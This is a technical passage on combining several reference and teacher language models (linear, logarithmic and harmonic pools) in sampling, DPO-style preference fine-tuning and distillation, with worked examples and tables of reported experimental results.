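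Averaging tokens can reproduce the whole-response pool if the weights change as the text grows. Di and colleagues prove that after a prefix u, meaning the text so far, the correct weight on reference i is

w_i · π_i(u) / Σ_j w_j · π_j(u).

By Bayes' rule, this weight is the probability that reference i generated the prefix, assuming one reference generates the whole response. After "New", reference 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.999, and "Orleans" gets a probability of only 0.001. The correction adds almost no computation, because a sampler only has to keep a running total of each reference's log-probability.

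The weights can shift quickly. Suppose one reference gave every token a log-probability 0.126 nats higher than another did, which is the average gap among the teachers in *Open-MOPD*. Over 100 tokens, it would give the passage about 300,000 times the probability. Normally neither reference is ahead at every token, so real weights move more slowly, but over a long response the linear pool often ends up nearly matching a single reference.

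### The logarithmic pool's sum over continuations

For the logarithmic pool, Di and colleagues show that the weights stay fixed but each token needs another factor. The probability of token a after prefix u is proportional to

Π π_i(a|u)^{w_i} · V(u, a),

where V(u, a) adds up the weighted geometric means of the references' probabilities for every possible continuation. It is the earlier quantity F, calculated for the text that follows the token, so it shrinks as the references' continuations diverge.

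In the example with the shared first word, V is 1 after A's first word and about 0.003 after the other first word. The two scores are then 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.003, and normalizing them restores A's probability of 0.998. Token-level pooling drops V and rescales at every step, so later disagreement between the references can't lower the probability of an earlier word.

Nobody can compute V exactly for an ordinary response. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^447 continuations of 100 tokens, and each prefix needs its own sum over them. The same difficulty arises when sampling from a single model with its whole-response probabilities raised to a power, which is equivalent to pooling the model with itself using exponents that sum to more than one. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes that the token-level version matches the whole-response version only when the continuation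 factor is the same for every possible next token. The gap between the two versions also narrows towards the end of a response, according to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), and disappears at the last token, which has no continuation.

Training can avoid computing V. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a developer can calculate a sum of reverse penalties from the policy's own samples without knowing the pool's normalising constant. If training accounts for how each token affects later tokens' penalties, its optimum is the whole-response logarithmic pool, tilted by any reward. If there is no reward and training adjusts each token using only that token's penalty, it settles on the token-level pool, and the veto in the shared-word example disappears.

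For a reverse penalty towards the linear pool, the developer should average the references' probabilities for the complete response and then take the logarithm. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights would anchor the policy to the distribution that often answers "New Orleans".

### How length can favour the wrong first token

The whole-response logarithmic pool isn't always the better target. Di and colleagues construct a case in which it comes to assign the higher probability to a wrong first token that the expert rarely produces. The only tokens are a and b, and a is the correct first token. The expert has a weight of 0.9 and starts with a 99% of the time. After an initial a, it gives one token a probability of 0.99 at every later position. After an initial b, it gives each token a probability of one half. The second teacher has a weight of 0.1 and always gives each token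 a probability of one half.

As in the earlier example with an uninformative teacher, the second teacher's only effect is to leave the expert with an exponent of 0.9. For a response of H tokens, the total scores for the two beginnings are

a: 0.99^0.9 · (0.99^0.9 + 0.01^0.9)^(H−1)

b: 0.01^0.9 · (0.5^0.9 + 0.5^0.9)^(H−1).

The first bracket is about 1.007 and the second about 1.072. Each additional token therefore raises b's odds by about 6%, and b overtakes a when the response reaches 68 tokens.

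| Response length | Linear pool | Logarithmic, whole responses | Logarithmic, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 40 | 0.941 | 0.845 | 0.984 |
| 68 | 0.941 | 0.487 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.114 | 0.984 |
| 200 | 0.941 | 0.0002 | 0.984 |

The table shows the probability that a response starts with a. Under the linear pool, this probability doesn't depend on length, because it depends only on how often each teacher starts with a, by the marginalisation property.

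The reversal happens because the exponent increases the combined share of the many unlikely responses that begin with b. At 100 tokens, the expert gives the response consisting entirely of a's a probability of 37%, and it gives each of the 2^99 responses beginning with b about 10^-32. The exponent preserves this ranking, so the all-a response is still the most likely in the pool. But its probability falls to 2.4%, while the responses beginning with b have a combined probability of 89%.

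Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a general formula for the gap. Raising whole responses to a power α, instead of each token, multiplies the odds of token a over token b by

exp( (1 − α) · (H_α(a) − H_α(b)) ),

where H_α is the *Rényi entropy* of the text that follows each token, a measure of how widely its probability is spread. They prove this for α above one, but the same algebra holds at 0.9. Below one, the whole-response version favours tokens with many unlikely continuations. Above one, it favours tokens with a few likely ones.

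Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, illustrate how squaring the weights of whole responses can favor a different first token than squaring the weights of single tokens. Suppose a model gives the two-token responses ab, ba and bb relative weights of 40, 25 and 25. Squaring the whole-response weights gives 1,600 for the response that starts with a and a total of 1,250 for the two that start with b, so a is the more likely first token. The first-token weights are 40 for a and 50 for b, and squaring those gives 1,600 and 2,500, so b is more likely. Karan and Du describe the belief that the two procedures are equivalent as a common misconception.

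By this formula, the wrong start in the example from Di and colleagues becomes more likely than the right one once the text after it has about 41 nats more total entropy. If the teachers had equal weights, the reversal would happen at only ten tokens. Di and colleagues prove that some pair of teachers produces such a reversal at every sufficiently large length, however small the uniform teacher's weight. A uniform teacher is again an extreme case. A fairly small reward difference can also correct the problem: at 100 tokens, responses starting with *a* need an advantage of only about 2.1β over the others to make the two starts equally likely.

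### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling on text from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to look for answers that fit both. They searched with the token-level product to generate 200 completions, then scored each one under that product, the whole-response product, and a third prompt that combined the first two, "My favorite physicist and author is".

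The whole-response scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the third prompt's probabilities, while the token-level scores had one of 0.090, which was not statistically significant. Compared with the whole-response product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A word like "a" is a likely start under both prompts, so the token-level product gives it a high probability regardless of what follows.

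This comparison uses only one pair of prompts on a weak model. All 200 completions came from a token-level search, so it leaves out any good answers the search missed. Still, a difference this large suggests that the missing factor V matters in ordinary text as well as in constructed examples.

### Approximating the whole-response pool

*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a way of approximating a distribution that one can score but can't easily sample from. Chan and colleagues use it to grow several partial responses, called particles, at the same time:

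1. Extend each particle with a token drawn from the token-level pool.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the sum of the pooled next-token scores before rescaling. For the logarithmic pool, this sum is low when the references disagree about the next token.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set of particles in proportion to their weights and make the weights equal again.

The second step corrects the error introduced by token-level pooling. In the example with the shared first word, about six of ten particles would start with A's word and keep their full weight. The other four would drop to 0.3% of their weight at the second word, so B and C together would hold about 0.2% of the total weight, as in the whole-response pool. As the number of particles grows, the weighted sample approaches the exact pool.

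On a task that took a single model about 0.3 seconds, token-level pooling took about two seconds, and sampling with ten particles took just under five. Models that divide text into different tokens can't share a token-level sampler, so Chan and colleagues ran combinations of such models one byte at a time, which took between 76 and 155 seconds.

### Accuracy on five tasks

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). For each model, Chan and colleagues pooled the distributions produced by two prompts, with equal weights and ten particles. The tasks were sorting words, writing SQL database queries, writing structured data in JSON, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). The table gives the percentage of the pool's probability that falls on correct answers.

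| Task and model | Each prompt alone | Minimum | Logarithmic | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, Llama | 37.1, 35.9 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Sorting, Qwen | 13.6, 4.5 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Sorting, Phi | 26.2, 25.7 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| SQL, Llama | 36.8, 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| SQL, Qwen | 54.5, 50.2 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| SQL, Phi | 36.4, 30.9 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 33.6 | 32.6 |
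| JSON, Llama | 83.3, 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| JSON, Qwen | 95.9, 94.3 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| JSON, Phi | 82.3, 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 72.1, 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 66.8, 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K, Phi | 15.4, 5.3 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| MMLU, Llama | 45.5, 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 71.9, 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
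| MMLU, Phi | 73.5, 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool in fourteen of the fifteen cases and tied in the other. The minimum pool did slightly better than the logarithmic pool on sorting, SQL and JSON. The logarithmic pool beat the better of the two prompts in only eight cases, and lost to it in all three on MMLU. Both the minimum and logarithmic pools also fell short of the better prompt for Phi on SQL and for Qwen on JSON and GSM8K, though Chan and colleagues present MMLU as the notable exception to a consistent improvement.

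Chan and colleagues suggest that pooling helps most when both prompts do moderately well on the same questions, because there is little to gain when one prompt already succeeds or both fail. The kind of mistake probably matters too. Suppose two references each answer correctly 40% of the time. The logarithmic pool is always correct if they never make the same mistake, but it stays at 40% if they make the same mistakes at the same rates. Shared mistakes are more likely on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong answers, than in sorting a list of words.

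Whole-response pooling also did better than token-level pooling. With Phi on word sorting, the token-level logarithmic pool scored 26.2%, no higher than the better prompt alone, while the whole-response version with ten particles scored 28.5%. The minimum pool scored 26.6% at the token level and 29.0% with ten particles. Changing how often the sampler redrew its particles made almost no difference, so Chan and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the weights in the second step.

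When Chan and colleagues added more prompts to the minimum pool, accuracy kept rising for Llama and Phi but fell for Qwen on sorting and SQL.

The logarithmic pool doesn't do better on every measure or task. *Information from coincidences* (2026) pooled GPT-2's predictions across three paraphrases of each question and measured log loss on the next token alone, where the problem of continuations hardly arises. Geometric averaging did better on two tasks, arithmetic averaging on two, and the fifth was too close to call. When the task was naming capital cities, one paraphrase worked much better than the others, and the arithmetic mean benefited more from the confident predictions it produced.

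These experiments are limited evidence about anchoring. They measure accuracy on tasks with clearly right and wrong answers, involve no reward training, and don't test whether a pool suppresses harmful behaviour. The results in the table also come from pooling one model under two prompts, so both members would share any fault in the model's weights. Chan and colleagues report similar gains from combining different models, but they did not test reasoning models or the largest ones.

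### The accuracy ceiling of mixtures

The linear pool's weak results have a simple explanation. Let Y be the set of correct responses to a prompt. The chance that a response sampled from the linear pool is correct is

Σ_{y in Y} Σ_i w_i · π_i(y) = Σ_i w_i · ( Σ_{y in Y} π_i(y) ).

The bracketed term is reference i's accuracy, so the pool's accuracy is a weighted average of the references' accuracies and can't exceed the best of them. With fixed weights, the same is true of average accuracy over a set of prompts. But if the weights vary with the prompt, the pool can give more weight to the more accurate references on each prompt, and may then have a higher average accuracy than any single reference.

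The logarithmic pool has neither this ceiling nor the corresponding floor. In the A/B/C example, if A is the correct answer, both references are right 60% of the time and the logarithmic pool is right 99.8% of the time. If B is correct, one reference is right 40% of the time and the other almost never, while the logarithmic pool is right 0.1% of the time, compared with 20% for the linear pool.

The proof also gives a check on the experiments, because an equal linear pool should score exactly the average of the two prompts' scores. The measured scores are within 2.5 percentage points of that average except for Phi on GSM8K, which scored 3.9% instead of 10.4%. For Llama on SQL, the linear pool scored 39.3%, above the ceiling of 36.9%. A difference of two or three points between pools in a single row is therefore weak evidence, though the consistent direction across rows is stronger evidence.

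Chan and colleagues also use the ceiling to explain why earlier methods, which average next-token probabilities, often perform worse than the better model. The proof doesn't strictly cover these methods, because averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights does not produce a mixture of whole responses. If "New Orleans" were the correct answer in the earlier example, token averaging would be right 25% of the time, though neither reference model would be right more than 0.1% of the time.

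Token averaging can also fail in practice when models divide words differently. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, combined two models that scored 72.4% and 74.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Averaging at every token reduced the score to 59.6%, which they attribute to this mismatch. If averaging produces "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model that treats "Sofia" as one token has to continue from a fragment it rarely sees, and its next prediction may be nonsense.

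Yun and colleagues then averaged only where the word boundaries matched and the models disagreed, and the score rose to 77.6%, higher than either model's own score. The ceiling applies to sampling, but their method always takes the most likely token, so this result doesn't contradict it. If a linear pool gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.6, sampling gets it right 60% of the time, while taking the most likely token gets it right every time.

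The ceiling also does not apply to a policy that is trained on a reward and anchored to the linear pool. In the A/B/C example, a reward of 3β for B under a reverse penalty raised B's probability from 20% to 83%, above its 40% probability under reference 1.

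## Preference fine-tuning experiments with several reference models

Two studies have trained language models on human preference data using several reference models, and their results are nearly opposite. Le and colleagues found that two or three references beat one, while Wu and Echarghaoui found that one reference usually beats seven. The studies differ in policy size, how they measure success, and how strongly they keep the policy close to the references.

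### How a pooled reference enters the loss

For each pair of responses, DPO uses the log-probability a model gives the preferred response minus the one it gives the rejected response. Call this difference the model's *margin*, Δ. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · (Δ_policy − Δ_ref) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training widens the policy's margin relative to the reference's. The size of each update is proportional to σ( β · (Δ_ref − Δ_policy) ), so a pair has little effect once the policy's margin is well above the reference's.

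With several references, the developer replaces Δ_ref with the pool's margin. Suppose reference 1 gives both responses a log-probability of −100, while reference 2 gives the preferred one −110 and the rejected one −120. The references' margins are then 0 and 10. If people choose the preferred response 80% of the time and β is 0.1, training settles where the policy's margin is 13.9 above the pool's.

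| Method, equal weights | Pool's margin | Policy's margin after training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.0 | 18.9 |
| Harmonic pool | 10.0 | 23.9 |
| Averaged losses | – | 19.6 |

The linear pool has the same margin as reference 1, which assigns both responses a higher probability, and the harmonic pool has the same margin as reference 2. The logarithmic pool's margin is the average of the two.

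The last row shows a simpler method that averages separate DPO losses, one for each reference, instead of pooling the references. It ends up close to the logarithmic pool as long as the references' margins, multiplied by β, don't differ by much more than one.

### MRPO against a single reference

Le and colleagues combine harmonic pooling, clipping and pair-by-pair weights in a method they call MRPO. Their main models were chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, each with about seven billion parameters.

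The first experiments used three small datasets: S1 (364 training pairs on general topics), S2 (502 on AI) and S3 (2,178 on mathematics). The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. Each column is labelled with the policy's starting model. The methods with two references also used the other model as a reference.

| Method | S1, Llama | S1, Mistral | S2, Llama | S2, Mistral | S3, Llama | S3, Mistral |
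|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one reference | 93.9 | 98.7 | 94.4 | 96.7 | 54.8 | 52.2 |
| Averaged losses | 95.6 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 41.1 | 50.8 |
| "Mean Ref" | 95.9 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 45.6 | 51.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, two penalties | 67.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 | 88.8 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| MRPO | 97.2 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 61.3 | 56.0 |

MRPO scored highest in every column, though its lead over DPO on S2 when fine-tuning Mistral is much smaller than the variation between runs. Guessing would score 50% on S3. S3 has only 242 test pairs, so MRPO's lead there when fine-tuning Llama is about 16 pairs.

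The "Mean Ref" row could be the most relevant, but the paper doesn't define it, so its anchor could be linear or logarithmic. The reinforcement learning row has a logarithmic anchor, because it optimises the sum of reverse KL penalties directly. Le and colleagues attribute its low scores to unstable training, so those scores are weak evidence about logarithmic pooling.

Le and colleagues' accuracy measure also makes the rows hard to compare. They count a pair as correct if the policy's margin is above the reference's, using the pooled reference for MRPO and a single reference for the other methods. The same policy, with a margin of 2, would therefore be counted as wrong against a single reference with a margin of 3 but right against a pooled reference with a margin of 1. Some of MRPO's lead could come from this difference in references.

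Their comparison of written responses avoids the problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged answers to 300 prompts from each of two test sets. On HH-RLHF, a set about helpfulness and harmlessness, it chose MRPO's answer over DPO's for 45.0% of the prompts and DPO's for 31.3%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the figures were 24.0% and 15.3%. The rest were ties. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

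With three references, MRPO's average score on six standard benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points above DPO's, depending on the starting model. The gains varied by benchmark. With Mistral as the starting model, the score on school mathematics rose from 53.7 to 60.5, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were slightly below DPO's for all three starting models. Le and colleagues give no error margins for these scores.

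They also offer a proof that MRPO makes larger updates than averaged losses do when the policy ranks a pair wrongly, and smaller ones when it ranks the pair correctly, but the inequality doesn't always hold. Suppose reference 1 gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −100 and −110, reference 2 gives both −120, and the policy's margin is −5. This is below both references' margins, so the pair counts as wrong for each. The harmonic pool's margin is 0, the same as reference 2's. At β = 0.1, the factor that scales the update is 0.62 for MRPO and 0.72 for averaged losses, so MRPO makes the smaller update, contrary to the proof.

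### What clipping does to the veto

Clipping made a large difference. On S3, with Llama as the starting model and Mistral as the second reference, MRPO scored 45% without clipping, below DPO's 54%, and the training loss sometimes became infinite. MRPO scored 61% with a clipping limit of 10%, but only 55% with a limit of 1%, because the second reference could hardly differ from the first. When the second reference was another version of Llama, training was stable even without clipping, but the best score was only 56%. Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references help more but need clipping.

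In the earlier clipping example, when the starting model's log-probability is −200, a 10% limit keeps the second reference's between −220 and −180. The table shows the equal-weight pools at these two extremes, before rescaling.

| Second reference after clipping | Linear | Logarithmic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −220 | −200.7 | −210.0 | −219.3 |
| −180 | −180.7 | −190.0 | −199.3 |

In the harmonic pool, the second reference can lower the log-probability by about 19 nats but raise it by only 0.7. It can still suppress what the starting model does, but it can't make a new behaviour much more likely. At β = 0.1, 1.9 units of reward can offset a 19-nat reduction, whereas an unclipped reduction of several hundred nats would need tens of units. In the linear pool, the second reference can raise the log-probability much more than it can lower it.

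MRPO's actual limits are usually tighter because it divides the 10% between the two responses in a pair. If both responses are equally likely under the reference models, each gets 5%.

For short responses, clipping removes almost all of the veto. In the A/B/C example, with reference 1 as the starting model and a limit of 10%, clipping raises reference 2's probability for B from one in a million to 0.37. The harmonic pool then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.61, 0.39 and 0.0000016, almost the same as reference 1 alone. The linear and logarithmic pools would give nearly the same result after this clipping, so the choice of starting model matters far more than the choice of pool. Reference 2 no longer suppresses B if B is a harmful habit of reference 1, and the policy gets no help in learning C if C is a skill that only reference 2 has.

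### Seven references for a small policy

Wu and Echarghaoui fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B against seven references from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families. The references had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and one was the policy's starting model. Each run used 5,000 training pairs from either UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers to general prompts, or SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety.

Their main aim was to improve the pooling weights. Wu and Echarghaoui object that MRPO's formula uses the training labels twice and so encourages overfitting. But the formula depends only on the absolute size of each reference's margin, so swapping the labels would leave the weights unchanged. A more serious weakness is that the formula rewards confidence whether or not the reference is right. They tested four other rules:

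- weight each reference by its accuracy on held-out pairs
- weight it by its average confidence on held-out pairs
- weight it by its confidence on the previous batch of training pairs
- use one reference per batch, choosing it more often if validation accuracy rose after earlier batches that used it

All four beat MRPO's original weights on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, training with the original weights failed within five batches because the gradients stopped being valid numbers. The paper is inconsistent about which other runs failed. One passage names the previous-batch rule and another names the accuracy rule, although the accuracy rule produced the best result on that dataset.

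Ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every multi-reference method on SafeRLHF for six of the seven choices of reference. On UltraFeedback, the same six beat every multi-reference method except the accuracy rule with averaged losses, whose lead was small relative to the error bars. The seventh reference, Phi-3, was the most overconfident and most often wrong. Both confidence rules gave it most of the weight, and the resulting policies performed about as well as one trained with Phi-3 alone.

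The success of the accuracy rule doesn't show that accuracy is a good guide to the weights. Most of the references were about equally accurate, so the rule gave them nearly equal weights. A reference's accuracy was also only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the policy trained with it (0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback). The rule that chose one reference per batch had too little feedback to learn from, since roughly 30% to 40% of the batches left validation accuracy unchanged.

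Averaged losses did at least as well as the harmonic pool in almost every comparison, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found. This is only weak evidence that the logarithmic pool, which averaged losses approximate, is the better anchor, because Wu and Echarghaoui divide each log-probability by the response length before pooling. That step nearly removes the differences between the pools. For example, if two references give a 200-token response total log-probabilities of −200 and −220, the per-token values are −1.0 and −1.1, and their pools are −1.049 (linear), −1.050 (logarithmic) and −1.051 (harmonic).

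This also casts doubt on their explanation for the failed runs. They describe the harmonic pool as approximately the minimum of the references' per-token values and argue that subtracting two such minimums makes training unstable. In the example, however, the pool is very close to the average of the two values, not the minimum of −1.1.

### Whether the reference is only a check on fluency

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference data supplies most of the training signal and that the reference mainly keeps the policy grammatical. They compare using a reference to ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient towards zero to keep the estimates stable, even though nobody believes zero is the right answer.

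The settings in these experiments would have made the choice of reference matter little in any case. Dividing a 200-token response's log-probability by its length has the same effect as dividing β by 200, which lowers it from 0.1 to 0.0005. Early in training, a reference with a margin of half a nat per token would change the size of an update by only about 2.5% compared with a reference with no preference. A reference as extreme as Phi-3 might still have a noticeable effect, but most ordinary references should produce similar policies.

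Wu and Echarghaoui measure how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability per token than the rejected one. The policy generates no text during this test, so the experiment doesn't measure fluency either, and a policy could rank the pairs well and still write badly. The measure has the advantage of leaving out the reference, so it scores every method in the same way.

The policy's size may also explain part of the result, because a model with half a billion parameters has limited capacity to learn from one with 14 billion. Le and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with Mistral as a second reference. MRPO averaged 39.4 across the benchmarks and DPO averaged 39.2, a much smaller gain than with the larger policies. Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge the small policy as a limitation, along with the few repeated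 runs, the similar accuracy of the references and the untuned β.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues examine how a reference affects what a policy learns from pairs where the reference prefers the rejected response. DPO weakens its updates on such a pair as soon as the policy's margin passes the reference's, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. For example, if the reference's margin is −30, the policy's is −10 and β is 0.1, the factor that scales the update is 0.12. It would be 0.73 if the reference had no preference.

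A second reference model could help with the pairs that Yuan and colleagues describe. If its margin is 10, the equally weighted logarithmic pool has a margin of −10 and the factor rises to 0.5. The harmonic pool would help only if the second reference assigned the responses less probability than the first did, and the linear pool would help only if it assigned them more.

### Averaging parameters instead of probabilities

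In 2024 Chegini and colleagues proposed SALSA, which averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models and uses the result as a single reference. Averaging parameters is closer to logarithmic pooling than to linear pooling. If a model's scores for possible next tokens changed in proportion to its parameters, averaging two models' parameters would also average their scores, and averaging scores gives the logarithmic pool of their next-token probabilities.

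Real networks only approximate this, and only when the models' parameters are close together, as they may be after light fine-tuning from a common base. The method can't combine models with different architectures, such as the seven references that Wu and Echarghaoui used. Even when the approximation is good, the method pools token by token, so it can miss a veto that depends on how a response continues.

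The averaged model takes little compute to use because each response needs only one reference score. This advantage is small in DPO because the training responses are fixed, so a developer can compute every reference's log-probabilities once and store them, as Le and colleagues recommend. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses, and every reference would have to score each one if the developer used a pool of probabilities.

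### Testing a logarithmic anchor against a linear one

None of these experiments clearly compares a logarithmic anchor with a linear one and records which behaviours appear or vanish. The two-anchor experiment by He and colleagues, for example, used only reverse KL penalties. According to Wu and Echarghaoui, Aminian and colleagues tested their methods with only two references, so it is still an open question how the exact logarithmic pool behaves with more than two.

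A useful test would train one policy against each pool of two references with known differences, then count how often each policy shows behaviours that only one reference has. The policies should move equally far from their anchors, because the same β allows different amounts of movement under different pools. The next table shows the result this test would give in the A/B/C example if only B earned a reward.

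| Policy | KL from its own anchor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.22 nats | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.22 nats | 93% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic, with B matched at 50% | 2.7 nats | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |

With equal KL, the policy anchored to the linear pool gives the rewarded response about seven times as often as the policy anchored to the logarithmic pool. If a developer instead matched the policies on reward, as in the last row, both would score the same on a benchmark that measured only B. But in 1,000 responses, C would appear about 125 times under the linear pool and probably once or not at all under the logarithmic pool.

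The KL divergence should not be measured from the policy's starting model. If both policies started from reference 1 and reached 50% for B, the policy anchored to the linear pool would have a divergence of 1.4 nats from reference 1, and the one anchored to the logarithmic pool would have 0.02. Nearly all the difference comes from C, which reference 1 almost never produces, so matching the policies on this divergence would penalise the linear pool for preserving reference 2's skill.

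## Distillation from several teachers

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. There is usually no reward, so the teacher is the target and not just an anchor. Di and colleagues treat the student's starting model as one more teacher. They call this a simplification, but for some objectives it is exact. Suppose a developer applies a reverse KL penalty towards a teacher T and another, of strength β, towards the starting model π_0. The best student is then

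T^(1/(1+β)) · π_0^(β/(1+β)), rescaled.

This is a logarithmic pool in which the starting model has a weight of 0.09 at β = 0.1. Fine-tuning on ten teacher responses for every one from the starting model gives the starting model the same weight in a linear pool.

### Who writes the responses

In *off-policy* distillation, the teachers generate responses and the student learns to imitate them. In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates the responses and the teachers supply log-probabilities for each token. Di and colleagues prove that, with several teachers, off-policy distillation leads to the linear pool and on-policy distillation leads to the logarithmic pool, given the KL direction usually used with each method.

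If the two references from the A/B/C example serve as teachers and each generates half of 1,000 responses, about 600 will be A, 200 B and 200 C. Fine-tuning fits the student to these frequencies, which are the linear pool.

When the student writes B and a randomly chosen teacher scores it, the log-probability is −0.9 under the first teacher and −13.8 under the second. Their average, −7.4, is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two teachers' probabilities. Because the student wrote the text, it carries no information about which teacher will score it, so the teachers' weights stay fixed as the response grows, whereas the weights in a linear pool change with the text.

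The developer may never choose these weights explicitly. In the analysis by Di and colleagues, a teacher's weight on a prompt is its share of that prompt's appearances in the training data. If a prompt appears three times as often with the coding teacher as with the mathematics teacher, the coding teacher's weight is 0.75. If it appears with only one teacher, that teacher's weight is 1 and no pooling occurs.

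Di and colleagues also bound the *regret*, here the student's total divergence from its target over T rounds of training. Both bounds grow like log T, so the average divergence per round shrinks towards zero. Because log-probabilities have no lower limit, the on-policy bound also assumes that every teacher's token log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of a reference model's. Both bounds are proportional to the number of possible responses, so they give no useful estimate of how much data a language model needs. Each bound applies to divergence from a different pool, so comparing them doesn't show which pool is better.

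The source of the data and the direction of the penalty are separate choices. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, describes a forward KL penalty on responses that the student wrote. If training adjusts each token separately, the four combinations have these targets:

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers write | Linear pool of whole responses | Geometric mean at each token, weights follow the text |
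| Student writes | Arithmetic mean at each token, fixed weights | Geometric mean at each token, fixed weights |

A student trained with forward KL on its own text would learn the teachers' token-level average and answer "New Orleans" far too often. *Micius-Flash* avoids this by using only one teacher for each response.

As with reverse KL penalties on a policy, training reaches the whole-response logarithmic pool only if it credits each token with its effect on later tokens. Practical systems often omit this credit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the discount factor to zero in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, so each token's update depends only on that token's log-probabilities. With several teachers per prompt, such a method would learn the token-level pool.

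### Pooling a teacher with its own student

The cleanest comparison of the two means is in *AMiD* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *AMiD* pools a teacher with the student, giving the teacher a weight of 0.1, to make an easier intermediate distribution. It then trains the student so that this pool matches the teacher. Within each row below, only the kind of mean changes. The GPT-2 scores measure word overlap with reference answers, averaged over five sets of instructions, and the other scores are accuracy on school mathematics.

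| Student and training | No pool | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, forward KL | 17.6 | 20.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2, reverse KL | 21.5 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2, fixed responses | 19.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2, student's own responses | 21.6 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 2B, mathematics | 24.3 | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, mathematics | 33.1 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Neither mean is consistently better, and each fails completely in one row. The scores may also be unreliable, because the paper reports both 15.9 and 22.0 for the geometric pool in what appears to be the same GPT-2 experiment.

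The teacher has so little weight that the geometric pool mostly follows the student, which may be why several of its scores are close to those without a pool. The arithmetic pool gives every token at least a tenth of the teacher's probability, so the forward KL loss on a token can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, even when the student gives almost no probability to a token the teacher favors. Shin and colleagues used a family of means that runs from the minimum to the maximum, and got their best GPT-2 results at τ = 2 or 3, which is closer to the maximum than the arithmetic mean is.

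These results have limited bearing on anchors. Shin and colleagues prove that if the pool of teacher and student matches the teacher exactly, the student does too, whichever mean is used for pooling. The choice of mean therefore affects how training reaches the target, whereas with fixed references it changes the target.

*DemoPSD* also pools a student with a teacher, which is the same model after it has seen a correct solution. The student's weight rises with the disagreement between the two, up to 0.15. The experiments trained a four-billion-parameter model on science questions in four fields. The pooled version averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a student that copied the teacher fully and 60.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On harder questions from outside the training set, the pooled version scored 54.4% and the full copy 46.5%.

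The paper argues for a geometric target over an arithmetic one but never trains a student on the arithmetic target. Its comparison with full copying tests whether to include the student at all, and the pooled method also had the advantage of a setting tuned separately for each field. The student's average weight was only 0.03 to 0.06, so the two means would hardly differ on most tokens, but they could differ on the few where the student and teacher strongly disagree. If the student gives a token a millionth of the teacher's probability and has a weight of 0.15, the geometric mean cuts the teacher's probability to about an eighth before rescaling, while the arithmetic mean cuts it by only 15%.

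*DemoPSD* also reports that the trained model's responses had 33% to 98% more entropy than those of the full copy. This doesn't favour the geometric mean either. The entropy of an arithmetic mixture is never below the weighted average of its members' entropies, so an arithmetic mixture of the teacher and a higher-entropy student would also have had more entropy than the teacher alone.

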